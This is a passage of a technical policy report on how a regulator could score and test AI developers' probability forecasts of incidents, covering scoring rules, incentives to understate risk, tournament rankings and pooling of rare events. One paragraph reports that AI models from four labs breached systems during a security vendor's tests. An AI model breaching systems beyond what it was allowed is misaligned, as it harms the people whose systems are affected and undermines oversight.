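There is a respectable case for the Brier score. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, observes that it penalizes an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally, and some theorists want that symmetry. Bickel credits Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, with proving that only quadratic scoring always gives the same expected penalty for stating q when the truth is p as for stating p when the truth is q. This symmetry may suit a forecaster who cares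 about absolute errors, but for a regulator, the difference between 0% and 1% may determine whether a developer takes any precautions at all.

The logarithmic score is less lenient towards optimistic forecasters than the Brier score, but it still penalizes overstating a risk more heavily than understating it by the same factor, unless the understatement goes to zero. As the table shows, overstating a 1% risk threefold incurs a logarithmic penalty of 0.92, about twice the penalty for understating it threefold. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the overstatement is nine times that for the understatement.

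Abaluck doesn't specify a scoring rule for the AI evaluators in his proposal, but he measures the forecasting ability of existing models in Brier scores. On ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI models on forecasting questions, he finds that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 consistently beats Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.015. On questions with a true risk of 5%, an evaluator that always answered "0%" would score on average only 0.0025 worse per question than one that answered "5%", a sixth of the difference between those models. A good average Brier score on general questions is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can tell a 5% risk from no risk.

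### Scores that depend on other forecasts

Earthquake researchers have also used a third score, the parimutuel gambling score, which works like a betting pool. Each forecaster stakes one unit on each question, split between "event" and "no event" according to its stated probability. Forecasters then share the pool in proportion to what they staked on the actual outcome. Its advantages are that it needs no reference forecast and lets forecasters skip questions.

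Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with three or more forecasters. If m is the average of all the forecasts, a forecaster that states q has an expected profit of

(q − m)(p − m) / (m(1 − m)).

When the average forecast m is higher than the true probability p, any developer that states a risk below m profits on average, and the lower its forecast, the larger its expected profit. Suppose the true risk is 5% and three developers state 15%, 5% and 0%. The average is 6.7%, and the developer that stated 0% expects four times the profit of the honest one. When the average is too low, the same flaw rewards developers for overstating the risk.

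With only two forecasters, the score is proper and on average ranks them the same way the Brier score does. Even then, researchers can misuse it by scoring each forecast separately against a common reference and comparing the profits. In the 10,000-cell example, with a reference forecast five times too high, this procedure gave the optimistic forecast the higher profit 33% of the time and the true one almost never.

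Comparing developers with each other doesn't have to cause this problem. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a "Peer score" based on the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's. A forecaster can't change the others' scores by changing its own report, so reporting honestly still gives it the best expected score.

### Unbounded penalties and floors

The main objection to the logarithmic score is that one event can outweigh all of a forecaster's other results. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a football example in which one person assigns a 100% chance to a draw and Brazil wins. That person gets the worst possible Brier score for the match but can recover in later ones. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is infinite, so no later success can make up for it.

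Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, regard this as an advantage. They recommend logarithmic scores for forecasts of human extinction and similar catastrophes, partly because these scores are more sensitive to differences between low probabilities. They also think a forecaster who wrongly declares a catastrophe impossible should not be able to regain credibility.

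The argument is less clear for precursor events. An optimistic reporter with a fixed k never incurs an infinite logarithmic penalty unless it states zero. With k = 3, its penalty for each event is only about 1.1 larger than an honest reporter's. The very large penalties fall on isolated blunders, which a generally honest developer can also make. Suppose such a developer overlooks one weakness and states 0.05% for an event with a true probability of 5%. If the event happens, the mistake adds 4.6 to the developer's penalty, cancelling the lead it would expect to gain over a k = 3 rival on about 210 questions. The Brier score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the same mistake would cancel the expected Brier lead from about 87 questions.

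Forecasts of exactly zero also create a practical problem for the logarithmic score. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) used Brier scores for forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open, where forecasts of 0% and 100% were fairly common. A logarithmic score would have required adjusting those forecasts, and the paper reports that it was hard to justify one adjustment over another.

One remedy is to limit how extreme a forecast can be. Metaculus accepts forecasts on yes-or-no questions only between 0.1% and 99.9%. On its "Baseline" scale, where a forecast of 50% scores zero, the best possible result is +99.9 points and the worst is −897. A single mistake can therefore cancel at most about nine successes made with maximum confidence.

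The restriction works well for events with a probability of several percent, but less well for rarer ones. A developer that honestly believes a risk is 0.01% has to report the minimum of 0.1%. An optimistic developer facing a true risk of 0.1% can't report less than that, so the minimum hides its bias. Over a thousand such questions, each developer's forecasts would add up to one expected event, although the first developer expects only 0.1.

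Another remedy is to accept any report and apply the floor when calculating the score. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains AI forecasters on their scores, notes that a logarithmic score with such a floor is no longer exactly proper. For example, if the regulator raises the probability given to the actual outcome to 0.1% whenever it is lower, a developer that reports zero loses 6.9 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. With a true risk of 0.2%, its average loss is 0.0138, against 0.0144 for an honest report. Reporting zero gives a lower average loss than honest reporting for any true risk up to about 0.27%, so a floor meant to limit the penalty for reporting zero encourages developers to do it.

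The regulator can avoid this by raising any report below 0.1% to 0.1% before calculating the score for either outcome. A report of zero then no longer scores better than a report of 0.1% when nothing happens. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) raises low reports in the same way, but with a much lower limit of one in a million, which caps the penalty at 13.8. Reports below the limit all earn the same score, so the regulator still can't tell them apart.

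The same paper uses the beta family, a set of proper scores with two adjustable numbers, α and β, that control how much errors matter at different probability levels. Setting both to 1 gives a multiple of the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic score. Values in between keep the penalties finite and still give rare questions some weight. With both at one half, the fifty 1% questions in the earlier example would supply about 10% of the expected gap, compared with 2% under the Brier score and 40% under the logarithmic score.

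A regulator should check how such a compromise scores low probabilities before adopting it. One of the paper's choices, with α = 2 and β = 4, would be a poor score for rare events, because with α = 2, mistaking one small probability for another matters even less than it does under Brier. The score does penalize a wrong, confident "no" twice as heavily as a wrong, confident "yes", which seems useful for catching optimism.

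### The forecaster's dilemma

A regulator may want to score only the cases where something went wrong, since most of the evidence comes from events. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) describes a recurring worry in risk management that proper scores give too little weight to extreme outcomes because they average over all cases. The public, by contrast, often takes an interest in forecasts only after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the lack of a warning. The scientists were later acquitted.

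Lerch and colleagues call the resulting problem the forecaster's dilemma. If forecasters know they will be evaluated only when a disaster occurs, their best strategy is always to predict disaster.

They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knew everything that was predictable about each outcome, while an "extremist" had the same information but added a large constant to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster had a better logarithmic score, 1.22 against 5.90, where lower is better. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist scored better, 1.88 against 2.30.

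Real forecasts show the same effect. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters could change over time scored best over the whole period, but the simplest model looked best in the weakest tenth or so of quarters. A government that judged the models only by downturns would have chosen the wrong one.

Suppose a regulator scores forecasts on yes-or-no questions and multiplies the score by w whenever the event happens. A developer with a true risk of p then gets its best expected score by stating wp / (wp + 1 − p). With w = 10, a developer that believes the risk is 5% does best by stating 34%. If the regulator scores only the cases where the event happens, the developer does best by stating 100%, whatever the true risk.

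Some people would accept that distortion because they think underestimating an existential risk is much worse than overestimating it. Karger and colleagues argue against building this preference into the score. They would collect unbiased forecasts and then let policymakers decide how cautious to be. A regulator can follow this advice by pausing a developer at a stated risk of 1% instead of 5%, without changing how it scores the developer's forecasts. The lower threshold gives the developer more reason to understate its risk, but an improper score would leave the regulator unable to interpret the forecasts.

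Some proper scores emphasize extreme outcomes, but in simulations by Lerch and colleagues they were not consistently better than unweighted scores at detecting the worse forecast. They can even favor optimistic forecasts, because when a score concentrates on a range where no outcomes have yet occurred, the forecast that gives that range the lowest probability gets the best score.

Selecting questions by the forecast instead of the outcome is a safer way to focus on rare events, and Lerch and colleagues show that it does not create the dilemma. For example, a regulator could decide in advance to examine every question on which a developer states a probability below 1%. Suppose there are 300 such questions and the developer's probabilities add up to 1.5 expected events. If those probabilities were right, the chance of five or more events would be just under 2%.

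## Ranking a few forecasters: evidence from simulated and real tournaments

A regulator that receives forecasts from several developers may want to rank the developers by score. Forecasting tournaments rank forecasters this way, and luck often decides the order, even though tournaments have many more questions than developers could answer about their own incidents and cover much more common events.

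### A perfect forecaster against a noisy one

*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* (Bosse, 2023), a Metaculus notebook, compares a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, with noisier ones. Bosse ran 1,000 replications with up to 1,000 questions each, drawing the true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1. To make a noisy forecast, Bosse converted the true probability to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), added a random number that averaged zero, and converted the result back. On the log-odds scale, a move from 94.5% to 99.5% is much larger than one from 50% to 55%, because it cuts the forecaster's stated chance of being wrong by a factor of 11, from 5.5% to 0.5%. Bosse then compared logarithmic scores with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between two forecasters on the same questions is larger than chance would explain.

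With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose errors still averaged 6.5 percentage points, beat the perfect one about 24% of the time.

A short calculation reproduces these figures and shows why rare events make the contest harder. For a small error d in log odds, the expected loss in logarithmic score on one question is about p(1 − p)d²/2. The difference between the two forecasters' scores has a variance of about p(1 − p)d². If v is the average of p(1 − p) over N questions and s is the standard deviation of the noise, the perfect forecaster's expected lead is

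√(Nv) × s/2

standard deviations. In Bosse's set-up, v is 1/6. Over 50 questions, the lead is 1.44 standard deviations for the noisiest forecaster (s = 1) and 0.72 for the one with half the noise, so they should win about 7% and 24% of the time.

The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to v. If every event has a true probability of 5%, v is 0.0475, and the same contest needs 3.5 times as many questions. At 1%, it needs 17 times as many.

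An optimistic reporter with k = 3 understates the log odds by about 1.1 on each of these rare questions, so its errors are about as large as those of Bosse's noisiest forecaster. But because they are all in the same direction, an optimistic forecaster can fail a count test that a noisy one passes. Optimism can hurt a forecaster's ranking less than noise does, because when no events happen, an optimistic forecaster always outscores an honest one, while a noisy forecaster does so only if its errors are downward on balance.

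### Why the best forecaster may not win

Each additional contestant is another person who could win by luck. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probabilities by a fixed amount, up or down at random, and the contestant with the lowest total squared error against the outcomes won. In one-on-one contests, a contestant who missed by 10 percentage points beat one who missed by 15 points 78% of the time, and one who missed by 20 points 92% of the time.

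Aldous then entered 300 contestants, with errors ranging evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won.

The best contestants all made nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants did worse on average, but their forecasts varied more, and a few happened to err toward what actually occurred. In the simplest case, every true probability is 50%, so a perfect forecaster always scores 25 over 100 questions. A contestant who states 40% or 60% at random averages 26, but has about a 15% chance of scoring below 25 and beating the perfect forecaster.

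The paradox weakened when no forecaster was very accurate. When errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters won more often, although the winners were still less concentrated among the very best than one might expect.

Aldous also tried systematic errors, which are closer to the case of optimistic developers. When all contestants overestimated, the most accurate one had a comparatively good chance of winning, because it beat the others when fewer events happened than expected. When half the contestants overestimated and half underestimated, again with errors ranging up from zero, a nearly perfect forecaster was likely to win if the number of events was close to the expected number. Otherwise, some of the biased contestants did better.

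The best forecaster is less likely to lose by luck among six developers than among 300 contestants, but the risk can still be large. In the example where every true probability is 50%, a perfect forecaster facing five contestants who state 40% or 60% would lose to at least one of them slightly more than half the time.

That figure assumes the rivals' errors are independent, which Aldous considers one of the model's less realistic features. People who see the same evidence tend to err in the same direction, and AI forecasters also tend to agree. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven AI models forecast the same 104 soccer matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, so one model had little chance of getting lucky when the others didn't. Five optimistic developers with the same k would get identical scores on common questions, so either all of them would beat the honest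 one or none would. Each would have a separate chance to be lucky only on own-incident questions.

### A league table of six developers

Suppose six developers, one honest and five optimistic (k = 3), each answer ten questions a year about their own incidents. Each event has a true probability of 5%, so each developer has 0.5 expected events a year. The calculation below uses the Poisson formula and assumes that events are independent.

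An optimistic developer with no incidents always gets a better score than an honest one. If neither has an incident in the first year, the honest developer's total logarithmic score is 0.51 and the optimistic developer's is 0.17, where lower is better. Any incident would make the honest developer's score worse. The optimistic developer also ranks first under the Brier score and for any k above 1.

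Each developer has a 61% chance of a year without incidents, so the chance that at least one of the five optimistic developers has such a year is 1 − 0.39⁵, or 99%. Each has an 8% chance of going five years without incidents, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 35%.

The next table shows how often the honest developer comes first on total logarithmic score. For comparison, the last column assumes that all six developers answer the same ten questions a year, also with 0.5 expected events.

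| Years | At least one optimistic developer has no incidents | Honest developer first, own-incident questions | Honest developer first, common questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 39% |
| 5 | 35% | 14% | 71% |
| 10 | 3% | 16% | 73% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 20% | 87% |

For at least ten years, the own-incident table is less likely to rank the honest developer first than a random draw, which would do so 17% of the time. Clean records explain this in the first few years but not later. After 20 years, the honest developer's expected lead over each rival is about 4 points, but the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 16 because each developer's total depends on its own luck with incidents.

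Asking every forecaster the same questions removes most of that luck. But it may fail to detect optimism, because a developer could forecast events in the wider world honestly and still understate the risk of a breach at its own offices.

Starting a new table every year would make the own-incident ranking even less useful. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* points out that a forecaster who is rightly less confident than the crowd gains in the long run but will probably score worse on a small set of questions. Counting a forecaster's best rankings or top-ten finishes therefore rewards overconfidence. In the six-developer example, the honest developer has an 84% chance of never coming first in 20 separate annual tables. If the optimistic developers have different values of k, the winner in most years will be whichever incident-free developer understates its risk the most. A prize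 for first place would also give honest developers a reason to misreport, because truthful forecasts are not the most likely to win a tournament.

### Persistent skill in real tournaments

Despite this luck, rankings in real tournaments partly reflect skill. The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), the project ranked participants after seasons of about nine months and over 100 questions, then picked the top 2% as "superforecasters".

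Forecasters' ranks in one season correlated with their ranks in the next at 0.37 and 0.44. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.4 means that the better of two forecasters in one season has about a 63% chance of being ahead in the next. That is useful for choosing people from a large pool, but it is weak evidence for judging either of the two.

Atanasov and Himmelstein also report a much higher correlation, 0.75, from randomly splitting each person's questions into halves averaging about 21 questions. Effort may explain part of this persistence in accuracy. Forecasters who updated more often were more accurate, and how often each person updated was almost perfectly stable from one set of questions to another.

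Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied a later tournament run by the same agency. Among 326 volunteers, accuracy on the first 94 questions correlated at 0.36 to 0.40 with accuracy on the next 94, depending on the measure. Among 547 paid participants, who had about twice as many questions, the correlation was 0.54 to 0.60 on two of the measures.

They also found that once 20 questions had resolved, the volunteers' past performance predicted later accuracy better than tests of intelligence and knowledge did. At that stage, however, the number of forecasts people had made predicted later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. Past accuracy became the best predictor only after more than 40 questions, and adding past performance did not clearly improve the statistical model until 60 had resolved.

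These questions produced events far more often than a developer's questions about rare incidents would. In the volunteers' tournament, 100 of the 188 questions had more than two possible answers, such as price ranges for gold, and one of the answers always came true. On Metaculus, about 30% of yes-or-no questions resolve "Yes", so 100 of them contain about 30 events. A developer with 0.5 expected events a year would take 60 years to have that many.

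The Good Judgment Project also had an easier task than a regulator. If some of its superforecasters were merely lucky, the group could still forecast much better than average. A regulator that wrongly penalizes one developer can't make up for it by being right about the others.

### Ranking AI forecasters

On ordinary questions, a tournament of about 100 questions can reveal a large difference in forecasting skill, but not a small one. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a 2026 tournament in which 173 AI bots forecast 297 questions. None of the top ten bots was clearly better than the others. On 99 of the questions, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of ten leading bots by 1.25 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, the professionals would still lead by at least that much about a quarter of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals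 had led by 20 points on 93 questions, far too large a lead to be luck.

Similarly, *LLM-SoccerArena* found no significant differences between models over 104 soccer matches after correcting for 21 pairwise comparisons.

Using more questions does help to rank forecasters. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write and resolve 1,499 questions, 29% of which resolved "Yes". They compared five AI forecasters, then repeatedly resampled the questions to see whether the ranking held. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first in every sample. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat its smaller version in 99.1% of samples, although their average Brier scores differed by only 0.006. In a separate test on 500 questions, a research method that improved the score by 0.009 did better in 94.4% of samples.

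A contest may show no difference between forecasters because it had too few questions. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts on questions including 38 near-term ones that resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well overall. With so few questions, a modest difference in skill could easily go unnoticed. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. These models and superforecasters may be equally skilled, or the gap may be too small for the benchmark to detect.

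If you test many forecasters at once, some will look good by chance. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 with the market prices they had been given. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the market price, and none beat it after a correction for running 527 tests.

A formula from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov links these contests to the case of rare events. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average Brier advantage of α at a 5% false-alarm rate, a comparison needs about

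6.2 × 4p(1 − p)(b − q)² / α²

questions, where p is the true probability and b and q are the two forecasts. Their earlier figure of 350 questions for an advantage of 0.02 assumes that events happen half the time and that the forecasts differ by 15 percentage points. With those assumptions, an advantage of 0.005 takes about 5,600 questions. They advise against drawing any conclusions about rankings from fewer than 140.

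If an honest developer states 5% and an optimistic one states 1.67%, the expected advantage is 0.0011. The formula gives about 1,060 questions answered by both, or 53 expected events, close to the 60 that the earthquake researchers' method needed under the Brier score. At ten questions a year, that would take 106 years. Six developers form 15 pairs, and a regulator would need about twice as many questions to keep the false-alarm rate at 5% across all of them.

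## Pooling event types, developers and years

One type of incident at one developer produces too few events to test a forecast within a reasonable time. A regulator can collect more by pooling events across incident types, developers and years. But a pooled record measures only the average bias of its forecasts, and events with a common cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent events.

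### Different types of event

A regulator can calculate a single observed-to-expected ratio for all types of event together. If the developer understates every risk by the same factor k, this pooled ratio equals k on average. If the factor differs between types, the ratio on average equals the mean of the factors, weighted by each type's share of the developer's total forecast number of events.

Suppose a developer answers 15 questions a year about minor, serious and grave incidents at its own offices. The table shows how long the count test would take to detect optimism with k = 3, assuming independent events, a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and a power of 80%.

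| Incident type | Questions a year | True probability | Expected events a year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 23 |
| Serious | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 45 |
| Grave | 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 9,100 |
| All types | 15 | | 0.601 | 15 |

Pooling cuts the wait from 23 years to 15, but including grave incidents contributes almost nothing to this reduction. The chance of seeing one in 15 years is only 1.5%, and dropping the question about them would lengthen the wait by about nine days. If the developer fails the test, the regulator learns that the developer's figures for minor and serious incidents are too low. To conclude that the figure for grave incidents is also too low, the regulator has to assume that the same k applies to them.

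Medical researchers make a similar assumption when they combine hospitalizations and deaths into one "composite endpoint" so that a trial can be smaller or shorter. *The Role of Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors in Heart Failure Management* lists three conditions for doing this, which Montori and colleagues proposed in 2005. The events should matter about equally to patients, occur about equally often and respond similarly to the treatment. Precursor events break the first two conditions by design because they are milder and more frequent than a catastrophe. That leaves the third condition, which here corresponds to a shared optimism factor.

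*Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* (Bellos, Marinaki and Benetou, 2026) examined 38 composite endpoints from eight drug trials. In one trial, EMPA-KIDNEY, the drug reduced the combined rate of kidney disease progression and cardiovascular death by 28%. The estimated reduction in cardiovascular death alone was 16%, but the confidence interval ran from a 40% reduction to a 19% increase, so the effect on cardiovascular deaths remained uncertain. Across the trials, the composite mostly agreed with the gravest outcome when that outcome made up 50% to 75% of the events. In the developer's pool, by comparison, one event in 600 is a grave incident.

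A developer could therefore understate the risk of the grave incident without the pooled test revealing it, if its other forecasts were honest. Even if it called that incident impossible, the pooled ratio would average only 1.002. It could also hide optimism about serious incidents by overstating the risk of minor ones. If it stated 0.67% instead of 2% for each serious incident and 13.3% instead of 10% for each minor one, its forecast total would still be right.

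Testing each incident type separately would prevent errors from cancelling out like this. But each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, so the regulator has to use a stricter threshold in each one. It could keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5% by allowing 2% each for minor and serious incidents and 1% for grave ones. The next table compares the power of this approach with that of the pooled test after 15 years.

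| Risks the developer understates (k = 3) | Pooled test | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| All three types | 79% | 72% |
| Minor incidents only | 41% | 56% |
| Serious incidents only | 13% | 36% |
| Grave incident only | 4% | 4% |

Compared with a pooled test, separate tests lose a little power when a developer is optimistic about everything, but gain much more than that when it is optimistic about only some risks. Neither approach can detect optimism confined to the grave incident, because the 4% detection rate is no higher than the false-alarm rate.

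A regulator could also check whether a developer's optimism grows as events get rarer. *Risk models for breast cancer and their validation* (2019) suggests a Poisson regression for a similar purpose, because tests that compare many risk groups at once have limited power. The regression assumes that the number of events is proportional to the stated probability raised to a power γ. If γ is 1, the same factor applies to every risk, and if γ is below 1, the developer understates rarer risks more. But with the six minor and three serious incidents expected in 15 years, the 95% confidence interval for γ would run from about 0.1 to 1.9 if the true value were 1. Even a precise estimate would show only how the bias changes between 10% and 2%, so the regulator would have to assume that the trend continued down to 0.1%. Partial pooling, a Bayesian method, is a compromise that lets the factors differ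 between types but keeps them close together unless the data show otherwise.

### Different developers

Suppose six developers each answer the same kinds of questions about their own incidents, and together they have 3.6 expected events a year. If the events are independent and all six developers have k = 3, the pooled test takes 2.5 years to detect the industry's optimism, compared with 15 years for one developer. For k = 2, it takes 5 years instead of 30.

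The regulator could not tell from this result which developers were responsible. A pooled ratio of 2 could mean that all six have k = 2, or that two are honest and four have k = 4. The regulator might respond by doubling every developer's stated risks before deciding whether to order a pause. In the second case, the two honest developers' figures would then be twice the true risk, and the other four's would still be half of it. Testing each developer separately would also be slow, since one with k = 3 has only a 19% chance of failing after 2.5 years.

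Asking several developers the same questions doesn't shorten the wait, because it adds forecasts but no outcomes. A regulator that enters the same outcome once for each developer will misjudge the evidence. For example, suppose six honest developers each forecast a total of 0.6 events on the same questions. A naive pooled test would compare the count with an expected 3.6 events and fail the developers if it reached eight. But each event would be entered six times, so two actual events would count as twelve. The chance of at least two events is 12%, so all six honest developers would fail 12% of the time, although the regulator would believe the false-alarm rate was 3%.

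### Causes that developers share

Separate incidents can also have a single cause. In late July 2026 the security-testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular says the four breaches were one issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*), but the developers disclosed them separately. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) listed only three in mid-August, because Google's was not yet public.

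If four developers each honestly stated a 5% chance of a breach, the chance of all four having one could be close to 5% if one fault at a shared supplier can affect them all. If the breaches were independent, the chance would be 1 in 160,000. A regulator who wrongly assumed independence might take four breaches as overwhelming proof that the developers had understated the risk.

A simple way to model shared causes is to multiply every developer's risk in a given year by the same random number, which has an average of 1 and a variance of v. If μ is the average number of events a year, the variance of the yearly count is then

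μ + vμ².

*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Igilik, 2026) uses this formula for earthquakes. If events were independent, the variance would be about μ, so the second term is the overdispersion. That term grows with the square of μ, so it matters more for a large pool than for a single developer.

The next table shows how much evidence one year provides about the developers' bias. Each entry, 1/(1/μ + v), is the number of independent events that would measure the bias equally precisely. Each developer has 0.6 expected events a year.

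| Variance of the yearly multiplier (v) | One developer | Six developers | Gain from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 3.60 | 6.0 times |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 2.65 | 4.7 times |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.89 | 3.6 times |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 2.1 times |

With v = 1, six developers provide about twice as much information as one. Adding more would barely help, because a year can never provide more evidence than 1/v independent events, which here is one. A v of 1 means the risk varies a lot from year to year. If the multiplier follows a gamma distribution, a common choice, the risk is below half its average in about four years out of ten and more than three times its average in one year out of 20.

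With this distribution and v = 1, exposing k = 3 takes 21 years for one developer and 8 years for six, compared with 15 and 2.5 years if events are independent. Pooling still saves more than half the time. (The saving is greater than the twofold gain in information suggests because the regulator sets the failing count using the lower, reported risk, for which shared causes matter less.)

A regulator that ignores shared causes will fail too many honest developers. Over five years, the expected total for six honest developers is 18 events. Using the Poisson formula, the regulator would fail them at 26 or more events and expect a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. With v = 1, the actual rate is 19%.

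Earthquake forecasts show how large this error can be. Igilik studied weekly earthquake counts in areas of Central Asia, looking for weeks with at least three earthquakes in one area. A standard forecasting model that assumed Poisson counts predicted 0.72 such weeks over the test period, but six occurred. Allowing for overdispersion with one extra parameter raised the prediction to 4.45, which is consistent with six. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) also found that some forecasts of the total number of earthquakes failed a test that assumed Poisson counts but passed once the test allowed for overdispersion.

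The Italian study could compare the two formulas against counts from 20 five-year periods, going back to 1907. A regulator of AI developers would have only a handful of yearly totals from which to estimate v. It would fail honest developers if it set v too low, and pass almost any record if it set v too high.

Tasche describes a test of loan default forecasts that doesn't require choosing v. It treats each year's default rate as one observation and estimates the variation from the differences between years, so defaults within a year can be correlated. In simulations with five years of data, a stated default rate of 2% and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, the test detected the understatement in 99% of cases when the true rate was 5%, but in only 30% when it was 2.5%.

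With few events a year, this approach has much less power. For six developers with k = 3 and v = 1, the reported total is 1.2 events a year, the true average is 3.6, and the yearly count has a standard deviation of about 4.1. If the regulator estimated that standard deviation correctly from five years of data, the developers would fail at the 5% level only if the average count exceeded 4.2, so a typical record of 3.6 events a year would pass.

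### Comparing developers within the same year

Another way to deal with shared causes is to ignore how many events happened in a year and look only at which developers had them. A shared cause that doubles every developer's risk doubles the expected number of events but leaves each developer's expected share unchanged.

Suppose six developers have the same true risk, and one understates it by a factor of k = 3 while the others report it honestly. The optimistic developer's forecasts make up 6.25% of the industry's reported total, but it will have about 16.7% of the incidents. A test of its share of incidents reaches 80% power after 53 incidents across the industry. At 3.6 incidents a year, that takes about 15 years, however much the yearly risk varies. With v = 1, a test of the developer's own incident count would take six years longer.

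The comparison can't detect optimism that all the developers share. If all six have k = 3, each reports a sixth of the total and has about a sixth of the incidents, so they all pass as often as honest developers would. If five have k = 3 and one is honest, the honest developer reports 37.5% of the total and has 16.7% of the incidents. Its forecasts would look like the inaccurate ones because they would seem far too pessimistic.

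The method also assumes that a shared cause affects every developer in proportion to its usual risk, but a fault at a testing company affects only that company's clients. After a year with such a fault, the clients would look optimistic compared with developers that tested elsewhere. A regulator could count all incidents from one fault as a single event, but developers would then need to forecast the number of faults instead of the number of affected companies.

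### Lower severity thresholds

A regulator can also get more events from the same developers by asking them to forecast milder incidents. If near misses are ten times as common as serious incidents, the regulator can detect a given k in a tenth of the time, provided that the same k applies to both and someone records the near misses.

Incomplete records can hide the optimism that the regulator is trying to detect. Igilik's earthquake catalogue is complete only down to magnitude 4.5. Lowering the threshold to 3.0 increased the number of earthquakes from 711 to 1,589, but the catalogue misses many of the smaller ones. Busy weeks had been 8.3 times as common as the standard model predicted, but with the lower threshold they appeared only 2.8 times as common. One of the other models that had failed the test now passed.

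The error would favor optimistic AI developers. If a developer has k = 3 and records only a third of its near misses, the number of recorded events will match its forecasts on average. A developer that kept better records would be more likely to fail.

Asking about several thresholds at once may add nothing. Suppose a developer states the chance of a breach costing more than $1 million, more than $10 million and more than $100 million. A $50 million breach would resolve the first two questions as "Yes", but it is still one breach. If the developer understates all three probabilities by the same factor, its figures still imply the correct share of breaches above $1 million that also exceed each higher threshold. Once the regulator has counted the breaches above $1 million, the higher thresholds provide no further information about k.

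Using several thresholds helps when the bias depends on severity. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, simulated a bank whose model underestimated the probability of extreme losses. Counting the losses above a level that the bank expected to exceed on 2.5% of days revealed the error in only 6.9% of 500-day simulations. Using four levels, the highest with an expected rate of about 0.6% of days, raised the detection rate to 50.7%. But a single level with an expected rate of 1% gave 44%, or 57% when the test was only for too many losses. Much of the gain therefore came from testing more extreme losses, where the model was wrong. The bank expected about five losses beyond the 1% level in 500 days. A developer with one grave question a year would need thousands of years to reach the same expected number of events.

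### Shorter periods

Replacing yearly questions with monthly ones produces twelve times as many questions but hardly any more events. A 5% risk over a year is about 0.43% a month, so twelve monthly questions have 0.051 expected events, compared with 0.050 for one yearly question. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, found the same pattern in tests of whether variables are related. The tests' power depended on the number of rare events, and discarding most of the other observations caused almost no loss of power.

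Shorter periods help more when incidents are common, because a yearly yes-or-no question counts several incidents as one. If a developer has at least one incident in half of all years, monthly questions would produce about 0.67 "Yes" answers a year instead of 0.5. Shorter periods also let the regulator see whether a developer changes its forecasts as the risk changes.

Overlapping forecast periods can make the record look much larger than it is. If the evaluators in Abaluck's proposal forecast security breaches every month for each of their four time horizons (1, 3, 6 and 12 months), a single breach would fall within 22 forecast periods. A regulator that counted these as 22 independent events would condemn almost any developer after one breach.

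Earthquake researchers have to correct for the same problem. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, evaluated Italian models that issued a new forecast every day for the next seven days. Each earthquake therefore counts in seven forecasts, so their total of 1,834 earthquakes includes only about 260 separate ones. They compared the models with a test that allows for correlation between forecasts up to six days apart. For a count test, a regulator could instead use the one-month forecasts, whose periods don't overlap.

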